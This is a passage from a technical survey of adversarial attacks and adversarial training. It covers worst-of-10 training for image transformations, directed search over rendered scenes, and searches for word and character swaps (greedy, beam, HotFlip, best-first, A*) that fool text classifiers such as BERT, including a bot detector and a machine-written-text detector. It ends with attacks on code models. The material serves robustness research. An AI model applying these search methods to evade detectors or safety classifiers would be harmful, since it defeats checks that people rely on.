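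After ten rounds, the boxes still under consideration covered less than 20% of the range. Theau and Ducoffe overstate the result when they call the discarded regions mathematically safe. The method may later return to a box it has passed over, and it is guaranteed only to find the maximum eventually, provided the error changes smoothly enough. With one parameter, an ordinary fine grid is also practical, since steps of a tenth of a degree from −30 to 30 degrees take 601 passes.

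### Training on the worst of ten

Using the 775-point grid at every training step would multiply the training time by several hundred. Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 instead. Each time an image came up, they drew ten random rotations and shifts, ran the model on all ten, and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each in ordinary training. If every pass counts equally, that is 5.5 times the computation, and they put the slowdown at roughly six times.

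| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

The gain under the grid was about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. Testing only one random transformation per image would have shown a difference of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result is more striking because random augmentation had hardly improved on the standard model's 31.4% under the grid and had lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten avoided that loss. Accuracy under the grid on handwritten digits had little room to improve and rose from 95.8% to 97.3%.

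Adversarial training with PGD inside the pixel box did not make classifiers robust to rotations and shifts. Under the grid of these transformations, a digit classifier trained this way had 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the standard model, and a CIFAR-10 classifier had 6.0%.

Engstrom and colleagues also had the model classify several randomly transformed copies of each test image and take a majority vote. Together with worst-of-10 training, this brought accuracy under the grid search to as much as 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.5% on ImageNet. Voting helps only if the model is right on most random transformations, and it shifts some of the computation from training to use. Engstrom and colleagues expected a better search during training to help further, but they had none that was fast enough to be practical.

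### Random samples in larger spaces

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, had many more parameters to search. They wrote programs that turn a list of 13 to 69 numbers into a rendered scene with a known correct answer. The numbers control things like lighting, furniture and a person's pose. The adversary may choose any scene the program can produce, so there is no original image to stay close to. A grid with five values for each of 13 parameters would have 1.2 billion points. Rendering them all would take 16 days at 870 scenes per second, the speed of their simplest furniture program. At the same speed, even a grid with two values for each of 69 parameters would take tens of billions of years.

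They compared four ways of choosing or weighting training scenes. Uniform training draws scenes at random. CVaR (conditional value at risk) draws a random batch of 256 scenes and trains on only the 13 with the highest loss. CVaR resembles worst-of-$k$, except that the candidates are unrelated scenes instead of versions of one image. Tilted ERM (empirical risk minimisation) trains on the whole random batch but gives more weight to scenes with higher loss.

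The fourth method, Simple-PAT, directs the search using 16 separate searchers. Each draws 14 scenes from its own region of the parameter space, then shifts that region towards the scenes with the largest errors. Another 32 scenes in each batch are random. The searchers persist from one training step to the next, and the model trains on every scene they try, so the search adds little computation to ordinary training, whereas worst-of-10 discards nine of every ten candidates.

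The table gives the largest error that Nugent and Deng could find after each kind of training, averaged over five runs. The units differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Parameters | Uniform | Worst 5% of each batch | Batch weighted by loss | Directed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chairs, simple scenes (loss) | 13 | 4.78 | 3.72 | 3.21 | 2.16 |
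| Angle of a surface (degrees) | 25 | 43.4 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 27 |
| Human pose (millimetres) | 49 | 742 | 691 | 740 | 389 |
| Finding chairs, full scenes (loss) | 69 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.23 | 0.87 |

Keeping the worst 5% of a random batch reduced the largest error by 22% with 13 parameters, 12% with 25, 7% with 49 and almost 0% with 69. Weighting the batch by loss reduced it by 33%, 14%, less than 1% and 11%, respectively. Each parameter count comes from a different task, so the number of parameters may not explain the differences. But both methods helped most in the smallest space, as expected if failures occupy a smaller share of larger spaces. Directed search reduced the largest error by 38% to 65%, and its benefit did not decline as the number of parameters grew.

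The scenes Simple-PAT chose give some idea of what random sampling misses. For the surface task, Nugent and Deng divided part of the parameter space into 262,144 equal bins. Simple-PAT drew from its most-visited 0.1% of bins 176 times as often as uniform sampling would, so uniform training would have to run 176 times as long to see those scenes equally often.

Directed search can also miss hard cases. In a 15-run repeat of the surface task, two runs had a worst error above 40 degrees, although the median was 24.5. Other Simple-PAT models had a mean error of only 15.7 degrees on the scenes that caused those failures, so the search had probably missed a different hard region in each bad run.

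All these errors are lower bounds on the worst case. Nugent and Deng ran six search methods, including plain random sampling, with a million queries per method on each model, and then tested each model on the failures found in the others. The total was 150 million queries per task, and they still could not tell whether any search had converged.

### Searching some transformations and bounding the rest

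Text edits can also be too numerous to enumerate. A3T (augmented abstract training), the training method Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their string specifications, divides the allowed transformations into two groups. It searches the first group and calculates an upper bound on the loss that the second can cause.

The bound comes from intervals. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. A favourable review contains the word "nice", which the adversary may replace with "enjoyable" or "pleasant". Suppose also that the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative" is $2a + 2b - 1$.

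| Word | $a$ | $b$ | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| enjoyable | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| pleasant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Enumeration takes three passes and finds a smallest lead of 1.0, which corresponds to a cross-entropy loss of 0.31. The interval method uses only the ranges of $a$ (0.2 to 0.8) and $b$ (0.3 to 0.9). The smallest lead within those ranges is $2(0.2) + 2(0.3) - 1 = 0$, for a loss of 0.69. No allowed word has both $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$, so the bound is too pessimistic, but the true worst-case loss can't exceed it. In a deep network, each layer's output intervals are computed from the previous layer's, and the overestimate usually grows from layer to layer.

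The advantage is that following both ends of every interval takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes, whether a word has two alternatives or two hundred. Substitutions suit this method because they leave the rest of the text in place. A deletion shifts every later word to an earlier position, so each later position would need an interval wide enough for at least two unrelated words.

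Suppose the adversary may delete up to two of ten common words and replace up to two of ten others, each of which has three synonyms. There are 56 ways to make the deletions and, as in the earlier count, 436 ways to make the substitutions, so checking every combination takes 24,416 passes. A3T instead searches the deletions and bounds the substitutions, which takes 56 interval calculations, or about as much computation as 112 passes. It then trains on the highest bound it finds.

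If the search tries every deletion, that number is at least as high as the true worst-case loss over the whole set. A faster attack may miss the worst deletion, and the result may then be above or below the true value.

In a later paper, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, the same researchers (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni) use bounds for sets that are too large to enumerate. They certify networks that read a text one piece at a time, and train models that are easier to certify. They report that these models resist combinations of string transformations better than models trained with existing techniques.

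## Searching trees of word changes

When a set of reworded texts is too large to enumerate, an attack can change one word at a time and use the model's outputs to choose the next change. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* presents this as a search over a graph. Each node is a text, and an edge connects one text to another if a single allowed swap turns the first into the second. The search starts at the original text, and the transformation closure is the set of all texts reachable from there.

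Each swap must replace a word of the original text, so every edge adds one changed word and no path leads back to an earlier text. The graph is not strictly a tree, because swaps at different positions give the same text in either order, so two paths can meet. A search can still explore it like a tree, going deeper by changing more words and wider by keeping more alternatives.

The search also needs to estimate how close each text is to causing an error. Ivgi and Berant use the probability the model gives the correct label, assuming that a lower probability means an error is nearer. With two possible labels, the model errs once this probability drops below 0.5.

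No known efficient method always finds the best combination of changes. Lei, Wu and colleagues proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) that the problem is NP-hard, even for some mathematically simple classifiers. Practical searches therefore leave some branches unexplored, and they differ mainly in which ones.

### Greedy search

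Greedy search tries each allowed swap separately, runs the model on each result, and moves to the text where the model assigns the lowest probability to the correct label. It repeats this from the new text until the model misclassifies the text, the adversary has no swaps left, or the search budget runs out. It never returns to a text it has passed over.

Ivgi and Berant give an example in which greedy search fails. The correct label is "positive", and the best first swap lowers its probability to 0.60, while the second best lowers it to 0.65. The model misclassifies two texts in the graph, giving "positive" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, but both are reached through the 0.65 text. Greedy search moves to the 0.60 text, finds no error there, and reports that the attack has failed.

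Greedy search does have a guarantee when changes bring diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the highest probability of a chosen wrong label that the adversary can reach by changing only the words at positions $S$. The function is submodular if adding a position $i$ to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } i \notin B.$$

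In that case, greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The condition fails when two swaps have little effect separately but a large effect together.

Lei and colleagues proved that the condition holds for two simplified kinds of neural text classifier, neither of which resembles BERT. The guarantee also applies only to the wrong label's probability and doesn't ensure that the model's answer changes. If the highest reachable probability for the wrong label is 0.60, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.38, at which a two-label classifier still answers correctly.

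### Beam search and HotFlip

Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts at each depth. It makes every allowed swap in each of them, pools the results, and again keeps the best $b$. Greedy search is the case $b = 1$. In the example above, a beam of two keeps both the 0.60 and the 0.65 text and finds an error at the next step. It would still miss an error that could be reached only through the third-best first swap.

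Beam search is difficult here because it needs so many forward passes. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and a beam search of width ten has to test that many for each of its ten texts at every step.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced most of these tests with an estimate from the gradient. Their classifier represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the loss should change by roughly

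$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,a}}.$$

If the derivative is 0.2 for the current character, 0.9 for "p" and 0.5 for "k", the estimated gains are 0.7 for "p" and 0.3 for "k". One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every replacement in the text. A beam search of width ten that makes 20 changes therefore needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, whereas testing every replacement would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

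Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story moved the model from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". Using beam search with a width of ten and changing at most a tenth of the characters, they fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially when they required high confidence.

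The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is a crude assumption for a whole swap. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared estimated with true rankings in attacks on document retrieval. The gradient identified the best swap only 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. It is therefore safer to use the gradient to shortlist swaps and then run the model on each one.

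Gradients are also harder to use for whole words. Many language models split words into pieces, and Ivgi and Berant point out that the gradient method can't swap a word for one with a different number of pieces. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a word-level classifier, with strict limits on similarity and grammar, they found errors within one or two swaps for only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

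### Best-first search

Best-first search lets the attack return to texts it passed over earlier. It keeps a list of the texts it has evaluated but not yet extended, sorted by the probability of the correct label. At each step it removes the text with the lowest probability, makes each allowed swap separately in that text, and adds the results to the list.

After the first step in Ivgi and Berant's example, the list starts with the 0.60 text and the 0.65 text. The search extends the 0.60 text first. If all of its continuations have probabilities above 0.65, the 0.65 text moves to the top of the list, and the search extends it next and finds the error at 0.40. Returning to the 0.65 text requires no extra forward passes, because the model has already evaluated it. Beam search would have permanently discarded that text if it had fallen outside the best $b$.

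Backtracking helps little if the budget covers only two or three steps. If $n$ words are replaceable and each has $K$ alternatives, extending a text takes $n \times K$ passes. An average IMDB review needs about 350 passes per step, so with a budget of 1,000 the search would change at most two words, though the rules allow about 25.

Ivgi and Berant therefore split each step in two. The search first tries one stand-in word at each of the $n$ positions to choose a position, then tries all $K$ alternatives there. This takes $n + K$ passes, or about 101 for an average IMDB review, so a budget of 1,000 now covers nearly ten steps. They describe the stand-in as a mask that hides the word, but they used a randomly chosen synonym. The search has to find positions where the model is sensitive to rewording, and masking a word only measures how much the model relies on it.

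This shortcut can miss damaging swaps. If a word has one harmless synonym and one damaging one, and the stand-in is the harmless one, the position looks unpromising and the search may skip it. TextFooler also considers positions one at a time, but ranks them only once, on the original text. Ivgi and Berant's search ranks them again after every change, since one swap can alter how much the other positions matter.

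### Success as the budget grows

Ivgi and Berant compared the attacks on ordinarily trained models for IMDB and BoolQ. Random sampling did relatively well at first because it changes many words at once, which lets it test texts far from the original. It soon fell behind because it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. TextFooler also started well and then levelled off. After a few hundred passes, best-first search had the highest success rate. The table shows the models' remaining accuracy after 2,000 passes per text, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

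| Attack | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 73.1% | 62.1% |
| TextFooler | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Genetic search | 54.1% | 52.0% |
| Best-first search | 49.9% | 50.2% |

Both parts of the method contributed. Success fell without backtracking, particularly on BoolQ. Greedy search without the two-part step did badly because it used up its budget on the neighbours of a few texts.

Ivgi and Berant also tried a wider search, with a beam of two, which removes the best two texts from the list at each step and extends both. It did worse than the narrow search when both were limited to 2,000 passes. Each step takes twice as many passes, so the wider search completes about ten steps on an average IMDB review instead of twenty, and half of its passes go to the less promising text. They expected that it might overtake the narrow search with more passes.

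With budgets above 2,000 passes, random sampling and TextFooler did not improve, while best-first and genetic search kept finding more errors, though at a declining rate. The ranking of the attacks did not change, and Ivgi and Berant concluded that 2,000 passes were enough for comparing methods. That budget is not enough to measure true robust accuracy, however. Best-first search left the IMDB model with 49.9% accuracy, but TextFooler, the weaker attack, found errors on another 8.7% of reviews, so only 41.2% survived both.

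### What the choice of search is worth

New attacks often come with new rules about which swaps are allowed, so it is hard to tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better search. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) held the rules fixed and changed only the search. The table shows their results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, on long business reviews (Yelp) and short film reviews. The pass counts are averages per successful attack.

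| Search | Success, Yelp | Passes | Success, film reviews | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.9% | 118 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Words ranked by importance | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam of 4 | 65.9% | 5,033 | 64.6% | 170 |
| Beam of 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

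The ranking method deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's answer depends on it, then replaces words in order of their effect. The number of model passes grows linearly with the text's length for this method, and quadratically for greedy and beam search. Widening the beam from one to eight added 4 percentage points on Yelp with 6.5 times as many passes, and 6 points on film reviews with 4.4 times as many.

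Genetic and particle swarm search each keep a population of 60 texts, which they alter at random and combine with one another. Particle swarm search clearly beat a beam of eight on Yelp, but across all comparisons its success rate averaged only 1.2% higher, and it used about six times as many passes. Genetic search used more passes than the beam of eight in 11 of 15 comparisons and beat it in one. Researchers still develop such methods. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a genetic attack that sometimes picks more fitting replacements than two older attacks, such as "crying" for "tears" where one of them chose "greed".

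The choice of synonyms and filters mattered far more than the search method. On Yelp, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with one source of synonyms and its filters, and on 93.2% with another. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones, unless the tester can run many passes. Beam search also changed fewer words, which leaves fewer chances to alter the meaning. With one set of synonyms, it changed 3.2% of the words in a Yelp review, compared with 6.9% for importance ranking.

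A wider beam can also find altered texts that are more similar to the originals, even when it finds no more errors. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, as it checked 30 short passages for propaganda. They increased the beam together with the number of replacements tried per word. A beam of ten fooled the model on 93% of passages with 531 passes each, and a beam of 20 fooled it on all of them with 1,334. A beam of 100 took 16,500 passes and could add no further successes, but the altered texts scored somewhat higher for similarity to the originals.

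Attacking more robust models seems to require a deeper search. Across all tasks, most of the successful attacks by Fazla and colleagues changed a single word, and these attacks worked most often on the weakest model. Attacks with four or more changes were most common on the adversarially trained RoBERTa. A search that stops after two or three changes may therefore overestimate robustness, particularly for the more robust models.

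On the full set of propaganda passages, BERT-ATTACK, an older method, fooled this RoBERTa model 32% of the time with 118 passes per text, while beam search fooled it 97% of the time with about 10,300. But beam search could delete words and insert any word that fitted the context, even one with a different meaning, so this result doesn't show that the model fails on nearly every harmless rewording. People checked altered texts from a fact-checking task, nearly all of which targeted the same kind of model. Only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense, such as one about a band that "stopped being pants".

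### Finding the cheapest error with A*

Greedy, beam and best-first search can all return an error that takes more changes than necessary. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) gives each edge of the graph a weight, such as one unit per change or a price in dollars, and adds up the weights along a path. It uses A* search, which can prove that no other error has a lower total weight.

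A* ranks each input $z$ by $g(z) + h(z)$, where $g(z)$ is the cost of reaching it and $h(z)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost to an error. It always extends the input with the lowest total, and it stops when that input is an error. The result is the cheapest error if $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost. To see why, suppose the search were about to stop at an error with cost 5 when another error had cost 4. Some input on the way to the cheaper error would still be waiting to be extended, with a total of at most 4, so A* would choose that input first.

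Kulynych and colleagues get a safe estimate by ignoring which edits are allowed. If an input is a list of numbers and the length of an edit is the distance it moves the input, no sequence of edits can be shorter than the direct distance to the nearest error. Any lower bound on that distance can therefore serve as $h$. For a linear classifier with score $s(x) = w \cdot x + c$, the distance is exactly $|s(x)| / \lVert w \rVert_*$. When distance is measured as total absolute change, $\lVert w \rVert_*$ is the largest absolute weight.

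Suppose that a linear bot detector gives an account a score of 4.5 and classifies accounts with scores below zero as human. Three changes, A, B and C, each cost 1 and lower the score by 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The largest weight is 3, so $h$ is the remaining score divided by 3.

| Changes made | Cost so far | Score left | Estimated remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
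| B | 1 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| C | 1 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| A and B | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |

A* extends A first and finds that A and B together fool the detector. It can't stop yet, because B alone has a lower total, 1.83. Extending B finds nothing better, so the pair now has the lowest total and the search ends without extending C. Uniform-cost search, which uses no estimate, would have extended all three single changes first.

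Kulynych and colleagues attacked a real Twitter bot detector, a linear model with 88% accuracy, and found that disguising an account took 2.2 changes on average. A* extended up to 32 times fewer inputs than uniform-cost search. Multiplying $h$ by $\varepsilon > 1$ speeds up the search further, but the error it finds can have a cost up to $\varepsilon$ times the minimum. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the search ran about a thousand times faster, and every error it found still had the minimum cost.

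This kind of search can also prove that an input is robust. If the nearest error is three changes away and the adversary may make only two, the input is safe. Finding a useful $h$ for a neural network is difficult, though. Kulynych and colleagues tried a linear approximation on a non-linear model, and every error they found was the nearest one, but such an approximation can overestimate the remaining distance, so the search no longer guarantees robustness. Certified bounds would preserve the guarantee, but Ivgi and Berant note that they become too loose to be practical in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. As $h$ approaches zero, A* turns into uniform-cost search. A follow-up on tabular data, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), uses greedy best-first search for its attacks and adds a matching method of adversarial training.

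La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, computed upper and lower bounds on how far a text's word vectors must move before the model's answer changes. For the upper bound they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples further swaps beyond each first swap and extends the branch where the model's confidence drops most. The lower bound came from a certificate. For some film reviews and a small convolutional network, they could prove that replacing any one word with any other would leave the answer unchanged. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify texts in which every word may change to a synonym.

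### Training on what the search finds

Ivgi and Berant also used their search for training. In the online versions, half of each training batch was original texts and half was texts that an attack had just found, using up to 1,000 passes per text. With random search, this was worst-of-1,000 training. They counted a text as robust only if it survived both best-first search and TextFooler, with 2,000 passes each.

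| Training | IMDB robust accuracy | Training time | BoolQ robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1× | 50.0% | 1× |
| 12 random samples per text, offline | 60.1% | 11.5× | 63.0% | 13× |
| Best-first search, offline | 54.3% | 60× | 62.3% | 63× |
| TextFooler, online | 67.4% | 58× | 65.3% | 28× |
| Random search, online | 68.5% | 249× | 66.0% | 280× |
| Best-first search, online | 78.9% | 271× | 68.7% | 216× |

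On IMDB, training on twelve random samples per text gave higher robust accuracy than training on one text found by offline best-first search, and took a fifth of the time. The searched text gave higher accuracy than one random sample (50.3%) but lower than four (57.0%), which took 4.5 times as long as ordinary training. On BoolQ, the accuracy from one searched text fell between that from eight and twelve random samples, but random sampling again took much less time.

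On IMDB, repeating the search as the model changed (online) worked much better than searching once (offline). Best-first search gained almost 25 percentage points online, but training took 4.5 times as long. For a similar amount of computation, running a weak search repeatedly also worked better than running a strong one once. TextFooler, the weaker attack, reached 67.4% online with slightly less computation than best-first search needed to reach 54.3% offline.

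A second set of results makes it easier to separate the effects of search from those of online training. In this set, the offline random method also tried 1,000 texts and kept the worst. These figures show accuracy under best-first attack alone.

| Training attack | IMDB, offline | IMDB, online | BoolQ, offline | BoolQ, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 52.9% | 68.5% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
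| Best-first search | 58.6% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 69.0% |

On IMDB, switching from offline to online added 16 to 20 points, and better search added 6 to 10. On BoolQ, better search added 5 to 9 points, while switching to online added less than 1 with random search and about 4 with best-first search. On both tasks, better search helped more online than offline.

These tests favour the model trained on best-first search because they use the attack it was trained on. Under a genetic attack that neither model had trained against, its lead on IMDB over the model trained with online random search shrank from 10.5 points to 2.3 (81.9% against 79.6%), and under random attack it had no lead. The 10.5-point gap reflects real errors in the randomly trained model that best-first search found and the other attacks missed. But some untried attack could be equally damaging to the model trained on best-first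 search. Ivgi and Berant also ran the most compute-intensive IMDB experiments only once, so a difference of 2 points could be due to chance.

On SST-2, where sentences are short, the choice of method hardly mattered. Robust accuracy was between 83% and 85.3% after every kind of training that used altered sentences from the allowed set, and online best-first search was less than half a point better than online random search. A typical sentence has only a handful of allowed variants, so a thousand random draws cover nearly all of them.

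A trainer can also simplify the search itself. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained without beam search, applying all of HotFlip's top-ranked character changes at once after a single backward pass. This training reduced the success rate of the full beam-search attack from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on random character changes reduced it only to 95.6%. They attributed the model's remaining failures mainly to the test attack being stronger than the training attack.

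Greedy search is still used in training because it takes little compute. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector of machine-written text against an attack that runs during training and replaces important words one by one until the detector misclassifies the text. The attack then restores each original word if the detector still misclassifies the text without that change. It succeeded on 96.6% of texts against the undefended detector, using about 63 queries per text.

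Li and colleagues also varied how many queries the attack could make during training. A separate attack that paraphrases the text succeeded 70.6% of the time on the undefended detector, 10.8% after training with the smallest query limit, and 3.5% after training with the largest, so most of the benefit came with very little search. The average success rate across all the attacks they tried fell from 45.2% to 5.5%, but their own greedy attack still fooled the trained detector on 46.1% of texts.

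## Sequences of program transformations

An attack can also search through rewritten versions of a program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built one from edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Their $k$-adversary picks $k$ transformations to apply in turn, along with any names or strings they need, so as to raise the model's loss as far as possible. If $Q^k$ contains every such choice, and $q(x)$ is the program that choice $q$ makes from program $x$, the $k$-adversary solves

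$$\max_{q \in Q^k} L(\theta, q(x), y).$$

The definition describes an ideal, and any practical version has to approximate the maximum.

### Enumerating the edits and guessing the names

Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search in two. They enumerate the sequences of transformations but leave a hole wherever a transformation needs a name or a string. They call a program with holes a sketch. For each sequence, the algorithm does the following:

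1. It applies the $k$ transformations to the original program, which produces a sketch.
2. It puts a placeholder in each hole and computes the gradient of the loss at the placeholders.
3. It takes one step uphill and fills each hole with the word that now scores highest, much as HotFlip ranks character changes.
4. It runs the model on the completed program and keeps that program if its loss is the highest so far. The original program is the first one to beat.

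If a name appears in several places, the algorithm averages the gradient over them. Different holes must get different words, since giving two variables the same name could change what the program does.

Take a function with a two-line body:

```
total = a + b
return total
```

Suppose a model has to guess the function's name and gives the correct answer, "add", a probability of 0.80. The adversary has $k = 2$ and two transformations: R renames the local variable, and P inserts a print statement at the top. There are four sequences. Applying R then P gives the same sketch as P then R:

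```
print("HOLE1")
HOLE2 = a + b
return HOLE2
```

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with these gradients:

| Word | Hole 1 | Hole 2, first place | Hole 2, second place | Hole 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| delete | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| index | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The algorithm puts "sort" in the print statement and renames the variable "delete". It then compares the completed programs:

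| Sequence | Completed program | Probability of "add" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | total = a + b; return total | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| R, R | delete = a + b; return delete | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| P, P | print("index"); print("sort"); total = a + b; return total | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| R, P or P, R | print("sort"); delete = a + b; return delete | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The algorithm selects the last program, which has the highest loss. It has tried every sequence, but only one choice of words for each sketch. If printing "index" instead of "sort" would have raised the loss to 2.0, the algorithm would have missed it. Its result is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss, even when it enumerates every sequence.

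### What the hardness proof covers

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

The proof starts from finite automata, machines that read a string one letter at a time, move between states, and accept the string if they finish in an accepting state. Dexter Kozen showed in 1977 that deciding whether several automata have no accepted string in common is PSPACE-complete. From this problem, the proof builds a program with one variable per automaton, which stores that automaton's current state. One transformation takes a letter as its parameter and moves every variable to its next state. The loss is 1 if all the variables hold accepting states and 0 otherwise, so the adversary can reach a loss of 1 only by spelling out a string that every automaton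 accepts. A second transformation does nothing, which lets the adversary use strings shorter than $k$.

A small example shows why search depth matters. Suppose one automaton cycles through states 0 and 1, another cycles through 0, 1 and 2, and each accepts only in its highest state. Starting from (0, 0), they pass through (1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1) before reaching (1, 2), where both accept, on the fifth step. An adversary limited to four steps finds zero loss everywhere. With six cycles of lengths 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, all six automata first accept together after 30,029 steps. In general, $m$ automata with up to $n$ states each may need a string of up to $n^m$ letters, and the proof uses $k = n^m$.

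The hardness thus comes from sequences that can be exponentially long. If $k$ is fixed at 5, the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the number of transformations and words, and the theorem does not cover that case. Exhaustive search can still be infeasible, since eight transformations, each with a hole that any of 15,000 words can fill, give about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ five-step choices.

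The proof also relies on an invented loss function that is very different from a neural network's. The proof makes it very unlikely that any fast method is exact for every program, loss and depth, but sequences of five transformations that raise a real model's loss may still be easy to find.

### Training at depth one, testing at depth five

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested models that predict a function's name from its body. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model predicts. They used two Java and two Python datasets, each with 150,000 training functions, and two architectures from before 2020. Seq2seq reads a program as a sequence of word fragments, while code2seq reads sampled paths through the program's syntax tree.

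Their eight transformations add dead code, insert a print statement, wrap the function in a try/catch block, unroll a while loop by one step, replace "true" or "false" with an equivalent expression, or rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. All except loop unrolling leave one hole to fill. On one Java dataset, where seq2seq had an F1 of 37.8, the try/catch block lowered F1 by 2.5 points with a random name in the hole and by 9.4 points with a name chosen by gradient. Loop unrolling alone had no effect on seq2seq, but it made other transformations more damaging.

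For training, they used a one-step adversary and several shortcuts. They generated all the sketches in advance and refilled the holes only once per pass over the data, or once every two passes for code2seq. They also chose a single worst transformation for each batch, although the objective uses the worst one for each program. The models therefore trained against a weaker adversary than a true 1-adversary.

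The five-step test attack tried ten random sequences out of 32,768 possible and kept the worst result for each program. This took about 190 minutes for code2seq on 20,000 test programs. At that rate, trying all the sequences would take about 432 days.

The table shows F1 on a set of Java functions from GitHub (csn/java). "Augmentation" adds one randomly transformed copy of each training program.

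| Model | Training | Unaltered code | One-step attack | Five-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Normal | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| seq2seq | Augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| seq2seq | One-step, random words | 38.1 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq | One-step, words chosen by gradient | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Normal | 39.2 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| code2seq | Augmentation | 39.4 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
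| code2seq | One-step, random words | 40.0 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| code2seq | One-step, words chosen by gradient | 40.6 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

The five-step attack lowered the normally trained seq2seq model's score by 22.5 points, but lowered the score of the model trained on gradient-based one-step attacks by only 8.1. The second model also scored 5.5 points higher on unaltered code, so some of its lead under attack isn't due to robustness. Filling the holes at random during training raised the score under the five-step attack from 9.8 to 25.1, about three quarters of the improvement from gradient-based training, so choosing the words by gradient helped but wasn't the main source of the improvement.

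Across the four datasets, training raised F1 under the five-step attack by 15 to 20 points for seq2seq but only 5 to 12 for code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq gained less because one edit can alter many of the syntax-tree paths that the model takes as input.

### Does shallow training protect against deep search?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that training with a small $k$ can improve robustness to a larger one, at least for depths one and five. When the attack went from one step to five, the adversarially trained seq2seq model lost 3.1 points, while the normally trained model lost 7.4. A plausible reason is that a model that learns to ignore an irrelevant print statement and an irrelevant try/catch block may well ignore both together.

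The evidence supports that modest conclusion, but the deep attack was only a small sample. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried larger samples on the trained seq2seq model and judged that the attack's strength "saturates very quickly":

| Sequences tried | F1 | Further fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7 | – |
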